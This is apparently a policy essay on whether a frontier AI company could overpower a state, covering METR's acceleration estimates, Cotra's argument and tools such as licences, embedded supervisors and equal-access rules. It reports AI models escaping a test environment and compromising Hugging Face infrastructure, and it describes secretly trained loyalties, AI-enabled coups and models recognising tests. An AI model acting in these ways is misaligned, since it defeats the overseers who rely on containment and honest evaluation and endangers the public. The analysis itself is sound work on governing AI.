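The objection succeeds almost completely against arguments from size. Anyone who cites Nvidia's market value or Amazon's revenue as proof of state-like power has to attribute the same power to Walmart and UnitedHealth, which hardly anyone wants to do.

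This objection is much weaker against arguments based on what a firm does. AWS can, at short notice, stop other organisations from working, and Walmart mostly cannot. That is a good reason to treat them differently even though Walmart is larger. But critics who rely on this argument have to give up "technology firm" as the category. Their list would include cloud providers, satellite networks and payment networks. Whether it included Nvidia would depend on how quickly its customers could get comparable chips from someone else. Social networks would need a separate justification, probably the one about control over information.

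Visa controls access to a payment network that few shops could survive long without, and it has cut off a lawful customer before. A critic who wants public supervision of AWS should want it for Visa as well, or explain why the existing rules on payments are enough.

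## Could the leading AI company come to outmatch a state?

Visa and AWS can do serious damage by cutting off a customer, but neither could win a fight with the government whose laws it works under. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that the company with the most advanced AI might one day be able to. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Her argument has roughly five steps:

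1. AI does more and more of the work of AI research, so AI systems improve faster and faster.
2. A company a few months ahead of its rivals then has a far more capable system than theirs, because so much progress happens in a few months.
3. Meanwhile, people come to need AI to defend themselves against AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars.
4. Only the leading company's AI is good enough to defend against the leading company's AI, so police and armed forces depend on one supplier.
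5. The company can train the AI it supplies to be loyal to the company. Or it can keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten even the US military.

Software developers already use AI to find and repair flaws that someone else's AI could exploit. Cotra expects people to use AI to defend against financial fraud, propaganda and drones too. She sees a good chance that a lead of a few months will grow into a vast one, and she calls the weapons scenario plausible, though no AI company has this kind of power today.

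### What a three-month lead is worth

The same lead gives a larger advantage when capability grows faster. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the length of the lead divided by the doubling time.

METR usually measures a model's capability by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of about 27 hours. The table shows what a three-month lead would mean at that pace and at faster ones.

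| Doubling time | Leader's advantage | Leader's time horizon if its rival's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 1.8 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 1.2 months | 5.7 times | 153 hours |
| Half a month | 64 times | 1,728 hours, or about ten months of full-time work |

At today's pace, a company three months behind the leader is still a serious competitor. A three-month lead would give a 64-fold advantage only if progress were about seven times as fast as it is now. The advantage would also last only while that progress continued, since a rival could catch up three months after the leader stopped improving.

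The time horizons are uncertain. In March, Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) an estimate of about 12 hours for one Anthropic model, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The range was wide because METR had too few very long tasks to test the model on. METR has since added harder tasks.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that METR concluded Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3, and it guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

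Progress on an index that combines many benchmarks has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

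Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold in its safety policy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that one way to meet it is to make two years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and Anthropic may count an expected doubling of the pace as well as an observed one.

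In a filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic based its announcement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. It did not say in the filing how much acceleration it expected or when.

According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it is plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold earlier, by 15 July. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned towards thinking they had not. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

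Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found an earlier acceleration that coincided with the arrival of "reasoning" models in 2024. It cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR's newest tests give this some support. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Much of research is deciding what is worth doing, so AI may speed up the coding without speeding up those decisions.

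### Will progress keep accelerating?

Cotra's argument requires progress to keep accelerating, not just to speed up once. Suppose capability now doubles in 3.6 months and each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. After nine doublings, or about 16 months, the doubling time is just under half a month, and a three-month lead amounts to a more than 64-fold advantage in capability. Now suppose each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, because the easy discoveries run out. Nine doublings then take about four years, after which a three-month lead amounts to only a 1.3-fold advantage. AI helps with the research in both cases, but in the first case it helps enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the remaining problems, and in the second it doesn't.

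Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the process into three links. Better AI does more research work, more research work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's report shows that the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure about the second, because extra ideas are of limited use without spare computing power to test them. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without running short of computing power, which he thinks rules out the most pessimistic views economists have put forward, though a shortage could still appear later.

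Davidson calls a runaway loop "far from inevitable". Even without one, he expects progress to become two or three times faster once AI does all of AI research. That would cut the doubling time from today's 3.6 months to between 1.2 and 1.8 months, and a company with a three-month lead would then be three to six times ahead.

This is the most doubtful premise in Cotra's argument. METR has measured about a twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks, but nobody has shown that the speed-up will compound. If it doesn't, the leading company may be extremely valuable and hard to replace, but governments will have competent alternatives and a good deal of time to react.

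### From capability to power

A company whose AI can complete tasks 64 times as long does not have 64 times as much power. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale for AI capability has steps that each mark the same amount of improvement. Doubling the length of the tasks an AI can complete could matter little for one purpose and be decisive for another. In code-breaking, a slightly better system might find a flaw that every other system misses. Controlling a city, however, takes people or machines in the streets, which better plans do not supply.

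Benchmarks can also be a poor guide to how well AI does ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The projected length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He also addresses the objections that Anthropic may be far ahead of both firms and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Even if his ratios are several times too high, a company that relied on benchmark results to plan an attack on a government would be taking a very large risk.

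Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe more fully how an AI lead could turn into political power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might need far fewer people to help it.

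Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI that obeys only them. Someone could secretly train an AI system to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. A few people could have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. The people who benefit could be company executives, military officers or a head of state.

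Secret loyalty fills the largest gap in Cotra's argument. A company that sold AI to every police force would not automatically control the police, any more than a carmaker does. It would gain control only if the systems followed its wishes over their users' and nobody noticed in time. Outsiders might miss a loyalty hidden in training, but the company's engineers would have a chance to notice it. The conspiracy would need their silence, which gives it the same weakness as the coup in Moscow.

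### Would the government take control first?

Many people expect the state to act long before a company could threaten it. One reader replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, with the executive branch deciding what values AI systems have and when companies may release them. Ben Thompson's argument that a state will not tolerate such an independent power leads to the same prediction.

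Recent events give some support to the view that a state would act against a company that threatened its power. China moved against Ant within days of Jack Ma's speech, and the Pentagon threatened Anthropic over a contract. A government that reacts this strongly to a contract dispute over today's AI is unlikely to ignore a system that could defeat its army.

However, governments can react only to what they know about. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Officials have less data than the company, so they would probably notice an acceleration even later. Anthropic also warned that, as AI does more of its work, people at the company may struggle to understand and control some processes. Customers and rivals can see what a company's best model does if the company sells it, but they cannot study a model that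 the company keeps to itself.

The time available to officials also depends on how progress accelerates. In the example where each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, the doubling time falls from 3.6 months to just under one month over the first 13 months, then to half a month in little more than two further months. Officials would have a year of fast but manageable progress, followed by a very short period in which the lead became enormous. By comparison, the forced sale of TikTok took 21 months. Courts could also slow a justified takeover, as they slowed the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic.

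A president or defence secretary can still act within days if someone warns them, so Cotra's outcome is a good deal less likely in the company's home country, particularly if the government has its own experts inside the company. The objection applies much less to smaller countries, which have no authority over the company. For them, much depends on whether the company's home government would restrain it on their behalf.

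### Would rivals keep up?

Cotra writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. When the Pentagon cut Anthropic off, OpenAI was ready to supply the military. Anthropic and OpenAI also separately found weaknesses in internet cryptography, though outsiders cannot tell how much time passed between the discoveries.

If several companies remain roughly equal, police and armed forces can buy from more than one and use one company's AI to check another's. Cotra replies that the same three-month gap can mean a less than twofold advantage at today's pace but a 64-fold advantage at the fastest pace in the table. Today's close race is evidence that the gap is only a few months, which is compatible with her argument.

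The number of months could also change. A company could pull further ahead if its AI did more of its research, or its rivals could narrow the gap by copying its methods and hiring its staff. METR's lower figure for developers as a group doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic is pulling away. METR offers two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or that the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

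Competition also leaves companies that fear falling behind with less time to make their systems safe. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that AI that improves AI is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Fortune (2026) reports that in June Anthropic had supported a pause in development, but only if several leading laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions.

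Having several powerful companies also does not make the state powerful. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026) that if no company wins a monopoly, the companies will compete for power with one another as well as with the state, which could make the struggle more intense. He cites a Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat, in which AI billionaires spent more than $29 million. The bitter rivalry between the Dutch and English East India companies did not protect the people either company ruled. A government that can switch suppliers is in a much better position than those people were, unless the suppliers all want the same thing from it.

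### Chips, electricity and buildings

AI needs large data centres, which use enormous amounts of electricity and cannot move. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Much of this computing power belongs to other companies, which also have to obey the law. A government could order them to stop serving Anthropic, or have the electricity cut off.

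Developing weapons would expose a company further. It would have to buy materials, run factories and test what it built, which would involve suppliers and staff who might talk. Cotra does not explain how a company would do this before anyone stopped it. Cyberattacks are the main exception because they need no factory. A company might therefore be able to threaten a country's banks or communications long before it could threaten the country's army.

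The physical argument holds only if a government can manage without the service it would shut down. Even the Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately. If the same data centres ran a country's air defences, shutting them down during a crisis could be worse than giving the company what it wanted. Governments therefore have the most physical leverage before they depend on one supplier. They could keep more of it by running essential systems on their own computers, as the Pentagon already did with Claude, but they would still be using a model that somebody else had trained.

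### A government with the same AI

Some people who accept most of Cotra's reasoning think she should worry about the government instead of the leading AI company. A government already has police, soldiers and a recognised right to command. A president who wanted to cancel an election would only need to stop soldiers from refusing the order, and replacing them with AI would do that. Nationalising the leading AI company would put the most capable AI and the armed forces under the same person. The reader who predicted nationalisation expected it to bring its own dangers of concentrated power.

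Cotra's defenders can reply that democracies at least have elections and courts. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to control the company more or less indefinitely through a special class of share. Together with the employees, they can overrule the trust that Anthropic set up to oversee it. Users and foreigners have no vote on any of this. This difference in accountability is a good reason to prefer public control in a working democracy, but a poor one where the government controls the courts, and the AI itself could help a government gain that control.

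The objection weakens the case for solving the problem by handing the AI to the state, but it does not refute Cotra's account of corporate power. Training AI to obey the law rather than its maker, one of her two proposed remedies, would restrain a president as well as a chief executive. But it would not prevent abuses that the law allows, so a law-abiding AI could still carry out the kind of surveillance that Amodei refused to support.

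## Which of the older tools fit technology and AI firms?

Cotra's other remedy is to make AI companies sell any model they use themselves, so that no company has sole use of the best AI. This resembles a common carrier's duty to serve every customer. Most proposals for restraining technology firms adapt tools that governments have already tried on chartered companies, railways or telephone networks. The main proposals are conditional licences, public supervisors inside the firm, equal-access duties, structural separation, public ownership and limits on the product itself.

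*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that this kind of borrowing leads lawmakers into an "analogy trap", in which they treat AI as a product, as infrastructure and as a platform, and end up with contradictory rules. It finds all three analogies in the European Union's AI Act, and proposes instead treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and companies. This is a fair criticism of rules about AI systems, but it matters less for rules about the companies that make them. A court can fine OpenAI or order it to hand over documents regardless of what kind of thing its models are.

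### Conditional licences

The East India Company's charter came up for renewal every twenty years, which gave Parliament regular chances to impose new conditions. SpaceX is in a similar position because Starlink needs permission to operate in each country it serves. India licensed Starlink in June 2025, which gave the government some control over a foreign company. India's rules also make satellite operators route Indian users' traffic through ground stations in the country and let the authorities intercept it, so licensing gives the government a way to monitor Starlink's customers too.

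Training an AI model generally requires no such permission. A licensing law could require it for any model that uses more than a set amount of computation, and require the developer to reapply every few years. The United States has only a voluntary review of new frontier models, under an executive order of 2 June 2026, and the framework for that review was still secret in September. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI and its allies, urged President Trump to publish the framework.

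The EU's AI Act comes closer to a licence. Companies that sell AI for "high-risk" purposes, such as hiring or lending, will have to meet requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight before they put it on the market, though most will assess their own compliance. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so nobody can yet judge their results.

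Anthropic is promoting a bill that would let American regulators block the release of dangerous models. According to *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), it would apply to models that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Courts could still punish smaller harms afterwards, so this threshold doesn't support Ackerman's conclusion that Anthropic thinks a model should be allowed to kill up to 50 people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to remain liable even when they comply with AI legislation, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

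The bill has a more serious weakness if it applies only to releases. In one of Cotra's scenarios, the company never releases its best model. A licence would have to cover training or internal use to apply to such a company.

Licences can also be used against the public interest. Stigler showed how trucking licences protected established firms from newcomers, and an expensive AI licence could do the same. An administration that punished Anthropic for its public criticism could punish a company more quietly by delaying its licence application. A licensing agency would therefore need published criteria, deadlines and court review of its refusals.

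### Supervisors inside the company

From 1784 the Board of Control could read and rewrite the East India Company's dispatches. American bank regulators station examiners permanently at the largest banks. Similar officials at an AI developer could watch training runs, read test results and question staff, and would report to someone who could stop the work.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a much weaker version. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee all three. The accord had no dates at first. *White House says AI labs will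 hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to the following:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
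| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies have to hire auditors by the end of December but have no deadline for finishing an audit. They also make no firm commitment to the board meeting, which they only "will aim to" hold, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei called it "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as telling the companies to police themselves.

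Avani Desai, who runs an auditing firm, points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then be paid to approve them. Desai's firm sells accredited audits, so she has an interest in stricter standards, but she is right that two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. The auditors also cannot overrule anyone, as the Board of Control could.

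European law goes further. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their risks every year and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can inspect their offices and fine them up to 6% of worldwide revenue. It imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million on X, two years after opening the case.

The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes how OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office. But OpenAI also told the public, so it is hard to know how much the legal duty influenced its decision to report.

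Anthropic plans something closer to real supervision. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company promises to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk staff's. Amodei also wants legislation to require this. Until the law does, a company can withdraw the access when it becomes inconvenient.

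### Equal access

In *Munn v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court let a state cap the charges of grain elevators that farmers could hardly avoid. The EU's Digital Markets Act applies similar thinking to "gatekeepers". The Commission presumes that a company is one if it meets two conditions for three years running:

- it has annual EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion, or a market value of at least €75 billion;
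- it runs a service such as an app store or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

By May 2024 the Commission had named seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Gatekeepers may not rank their own products above competitors' or use business customers' private data to compete with those customers. Apple must also allow other app stores on iPhones.

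Apple did allow them, but at first on terms that many developers disliked. It charged developers who accepted its new terms €0.50 a year for each installation beyond the first million. An app with ten million installations would have owed €4.5 million a year, even if it was free to users. The Interstate Commerce Commission had the same difficulty with railway rates, since a right of access is of little use unless someone also controls the price.

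In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping developers from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million over how it obtained consent to combine users' data. Each fine was about 0.14% of the company's yearly worldwide revenue, and the maximum is 10%, or 20% for repeat offences. Apple has also withheld some features from European users and blamed the Act.

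The thresholds suit consumer services better than infrastructure, where a hospital with thousands of patients may count as one customer of Amazon's cloud service. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers even though they did not meet the thresholds. Equal-access rules also fit cloud computing better than social media, at least in the United States, because *Moody v. NetChoice* protects a platform's choices about which posts to show, while a cloud provider mostly runs what its customers give it.

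Cotra's proposal would extend equal-access rules to AI models. If police, rival companies and armed forces could all buy the leading company's best model, the company would find it much harder to overpower them. How well this works depends largely on how long the company could use a model before selling it. Suppose the law allowed two months for safety tests. At today's pace, with capability doubling every 3.6 months, the company's internal model would be about 1.5 times as capable as the one it sold. If capability doubled every half month, it would be 16 times as capable.

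The company could also technically comply with the rule while charging an enormous price or keeping nearly all its computing power for itself, so regulators would need to control price and capacity as well as access. Some models may also be too dangerous to sell to everybody. Anthropic at first held back its Mythos model from general release for that reason. An exception for dangerous models would be sensible, but it would exempt the models that Cotra worries about most. A better exception would let a government and vetted competitors use such a model while the public waits.

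One customer, the US government, has already asked for a stronger guarantee than equal access. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarises a presidential memorandum that requires departments to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify AI that American troops depend on. An army has reason to want this after the Starlink shutdown near Kherson. But the memorandum does not protect a hospital or a foreign government that depends on the same supplier.

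### Separation and break-up

In 1906 Congress stopped railways from carrying most of their own coal, and in 1984 the government separated AT&T's local networks from its long-distance business. Similarly, a court could make Google sell its browser, or a law could stop a cloud provider from competing with the businesses that rent its computers.

Recent attempts in the United States have mostly failed. The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta found an illegal monopoly in 2024, but in September 2025 he refused to make Google sell the Chrome browser. He instead banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. His reasons included the arrival of AI chatbots, which had begun to compete with search while the case was in court.

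The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta in December 2020 to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC lost in November 2025 because it had to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, not when it bought the companies, and TikTok had grown since then. The FTC appealed in January 2026. One can read this as competition working without a break-up, or as a warning that the facts behind a case can change before it is decided.

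There is a good argument for separating AI developers from some of the markets they supply. An article in Lawfare points out that a developer can learn from its customers' usage data how to build competing products, particularly in software and law. A programmer who asks an AI model for help with unreleased code may be showing that code to a future competitor. A ban on using such data, like the one in the Digital Markets Act, would be less drastic than separation but harder to enforce, because regulators would have to prove where a product idea came from.

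Breaking up the leading developer would be easier in one respect than breaking up AT&T, because a court could give two successor companies copies of the same model, whereas nobody could copy a telephone network. The successors would start out equally capable, each with half the staff and computing power, but their capabilities would diverge over time, especially if the best researchers all chose to work for one of them. Cotra sees keeping several companies equally capable as one way to prevent a single company from dominating, but notes that a tighter race leaves less time to make AI safe.

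### Public ownership

Britain nationalised its telegraphs in 1870, and Prussia bought most of its main railway lines within a decade. No democracy has yet nationalised a leading AI developer. The nearest American example is the chipmaker Intel, in which the US government took a stake of about 10% in August 2025. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with management on most matters, so the stake gave it a share of any profit but little control.

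Supporters of nationalisation disagree about when it should happen and what the owners should get.

- **After a failure:** Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the companies into national laboratories if investors abandon them.
- **In return for a rescue:** Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if taxpayers bail out the industry, they should own it.
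- **Now, and without payment:** Ackerman wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to take the companies and give their owners nothing.
- **By halves:** Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the government should own 50% of large AI companies.

Ackerman's version would probably fail in court, since the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. A half stake in each company at those valuations would cost about $1.7 trillion in total, or 5% of annual US output. Waiting to buy until they failed would cost far less, but a bankrupt AI company is unlikely to be the one that overpowers a state.

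The idea has some support in the current administration too. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, cites reports that senior officials held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or a portion of profits. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that the government has already begun bailing out AI companies, partly by investing in them directly.

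The main objection to public ownership is that it would concentrate power in the executive, particularly if AI replaced the soldiers and civil servants who can refuse a president's orders. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes giving legislators a say before major government deployments of AI.

The legislature could appoint a publicly owned company's board to fixed terms. That would help protect the company from interference by a president who respects the law. It would not stop the company's researchers from resigning, or keep the company from holding back a rival technology, as Britain's Post Office held back the telephone.

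### Limits on the product

American states in the early 1930s limited how much a truck could carry. Similarly, regulators could ban a particular feature of a platform. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act, and within 105 days TikTok made a binding promise to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. This was much faster than the antitrust cases, but the feature was new and TikTok could give it up with little loss.

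On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested that AI developers agree on a series of limits on how capable their models may become, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

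They suggest measuring capability by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads four words and had given them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 before seeing each one. Multiplied together, these come to 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, so on average the model gave the right word a one-in-four chance, and its perplexity is 4. A better model has a lower perplexity. A limit would therefore be a floor, such as "nobody goes below 3.5 until people can reliably monitor what these models do". (Real values depend on the text and on how a model divides it up, so companies would have to use the same test.)

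Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on perplexity. Developers measure perplexity after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, to teach it to solve problems and write code. So two models could have the same perplexity even if one was far better at research. Kaplan also thinks perplexity is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

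His objections seem right, and they are serious because a limit on the wrong thing can make matters worse. A company that reached the perplexity limit would keep improving its models in a way the limit did not measure. Regulators could combine perplexity with tests of what finished models can do, but models increasingly recognise such tests, so the results are becoming less reliable.

Cotra's other proposal limits whom a model will obey rather than how capable it can be. Developers would have to train models to follow the law over the company's orders. They would also have to set up internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to train a secret loyalty into a model. *Law-Following AI* similarly argues that AI agents should be designed to obey human laws, because they will increasingly be able to do things that would be crimes if a person did them.

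Laws conflict between countries, though, and a government can change its own. Someone would also have to verify the training. A test can show that a model obeys the law in the situations tested, but it can't rule out a hidden instruction that applies in other situations. Inspectors would need to see the training data and the records of who changed what, so this limit depends on having supervisors inside the company.

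### The firms' interest in their own proposals

Railways seem to have influenced the limits on what trucks could carry, which is a warning against letting an industry choose its own rules. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals.

OpenAI openly gives a competitive reason for shared limits. It says that pausing training of its most capable models in September hurt the company, and that cautious companies will fall behind if others don't have to do the same. The argument is reasonable, but it also means OpenAI would benefit from a rule that slowed Anthropic and Google while OpenAI fixed its own safety problems.

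Amodei wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to slow frontier development as a whole. Large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones. If every company hits the speed limit, one that is three months behind the leader stays three months behind, whereas under a fixed cap on capability it would catch up three months after the leader reached the cap. The speed limit therefore suits the leader better than a cap would, although it would also stop a three-month lead from turning into a 64-fold advantage.

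A proposal that serves its proposer's interests can still be right, and readers can judge it better by looking for parts that would disadvantage the proposer. Amodei opposes broad federal limits on stricter state laws and wants to keep companies' existing liability for harm. Both positions expose Anthropic to more lawsuits and more regulators. The perplexity proposal would be easier to judge if OpenAI named a first limit that its own next model might reach.

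Companies may also be unable to set limits by private agreement. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, because such agreements can restrict competition, as the railway pools that Congress banned in 1887 did. A public agency would probably have to approve the limits, which would at least give outsiders a chance to object.

### Comparing the tools

| Tool | Does the overseer have the information? | Can it resist capture? | Can it act in time? | Does it reach across borders? |
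|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional licence | What the licence requires | Weakly, since established firms gain from high barriers | Yes, if it covers training and internal use | To firms that want the issuer's market |
| Supervisors inside | Best of the six | Only if the firm can't choose or pay them | Early warning, but no power to stop anything alone | Mainly in the firm's home country |
| Equal access | Good on refusals, poor on costs | Fairly well, since rivals complain | Months to years | Within one market |
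| Separation or break-up | Good, after years of litigation | Fairly well, once complete | Rarely | Mainly in the firm's home country |
| Public ownership | Full access in principle | Poorly, since the regulator owns the firm | Possibly, in an emergency | Only through the owning state |
| Product limits | Only with a measure that is hard to game | Poorly, if firms choose the measure | Yes, if they apply before training | Only if other states agree |

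Supervisors and licences are the most useful combination. A licensing agency can stop what a firm is doing but may not know about it without supervisors, who can't stop it themselves. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) had a similar problem until 1906, when Congress gave it the power to require uniform accounts and power over rates in the same law.

**Information.** Public supervisors should see more than the outside evaluators that companies invite in. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence from its assessment, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell where evidence is missing, but not what it showed. A public inspector could read that evidence and act on it while keeping trade secrets confidential. Anthropic has also begun to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI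 agents and how it divides its computing power. These disclosures could become something like the railways' uniform accounts, but only if other companies report the same information in the same way.

Bank supervision has one modest protection against regulators being captured by the firms they oversee. American law bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave their posts, from taking a job with a bank they supervised. AI supervision needs a similar rule, because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them or could earn much more there. Public shareholding creates another conflict of interest. Prussia's government relied on the profits of the railways it regulated, and if the American government owned half of OpenAI, it would lose money each time it delayed one of the company's models.

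**Time.** The Google search case took almost five years from lawsuit to remedy. At the current pace, AI capability would double about 16 times in that time. Chesterman recalls a dilemma the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to control early on, but nobody yet knows what it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to control. Supervisors reduce the problem by collecting evidence from the start. A law could also specify in advance what evidence would trigger a pause, so that officials would not first have to ask a court or legislature for the power to order one.

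**Borders.** In 2024 the United Nations found that seven states had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and a hundred had joined none. Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that countries should adopt shared standards. Without them, a company can move some of its work to a country with looser rules, though moving a data centre is slow and expensive. The United States could impose any of the six tools on most of the leading developers, but not on their Chinese competitors. A small country can do much less. It can refuse a licence, but refusing will hurt it more than the company if its army or hospitals need the service. Apple obeyed European rules it disliked partly because the EU's 27 countries negotiate as a single market of about 450 million people.
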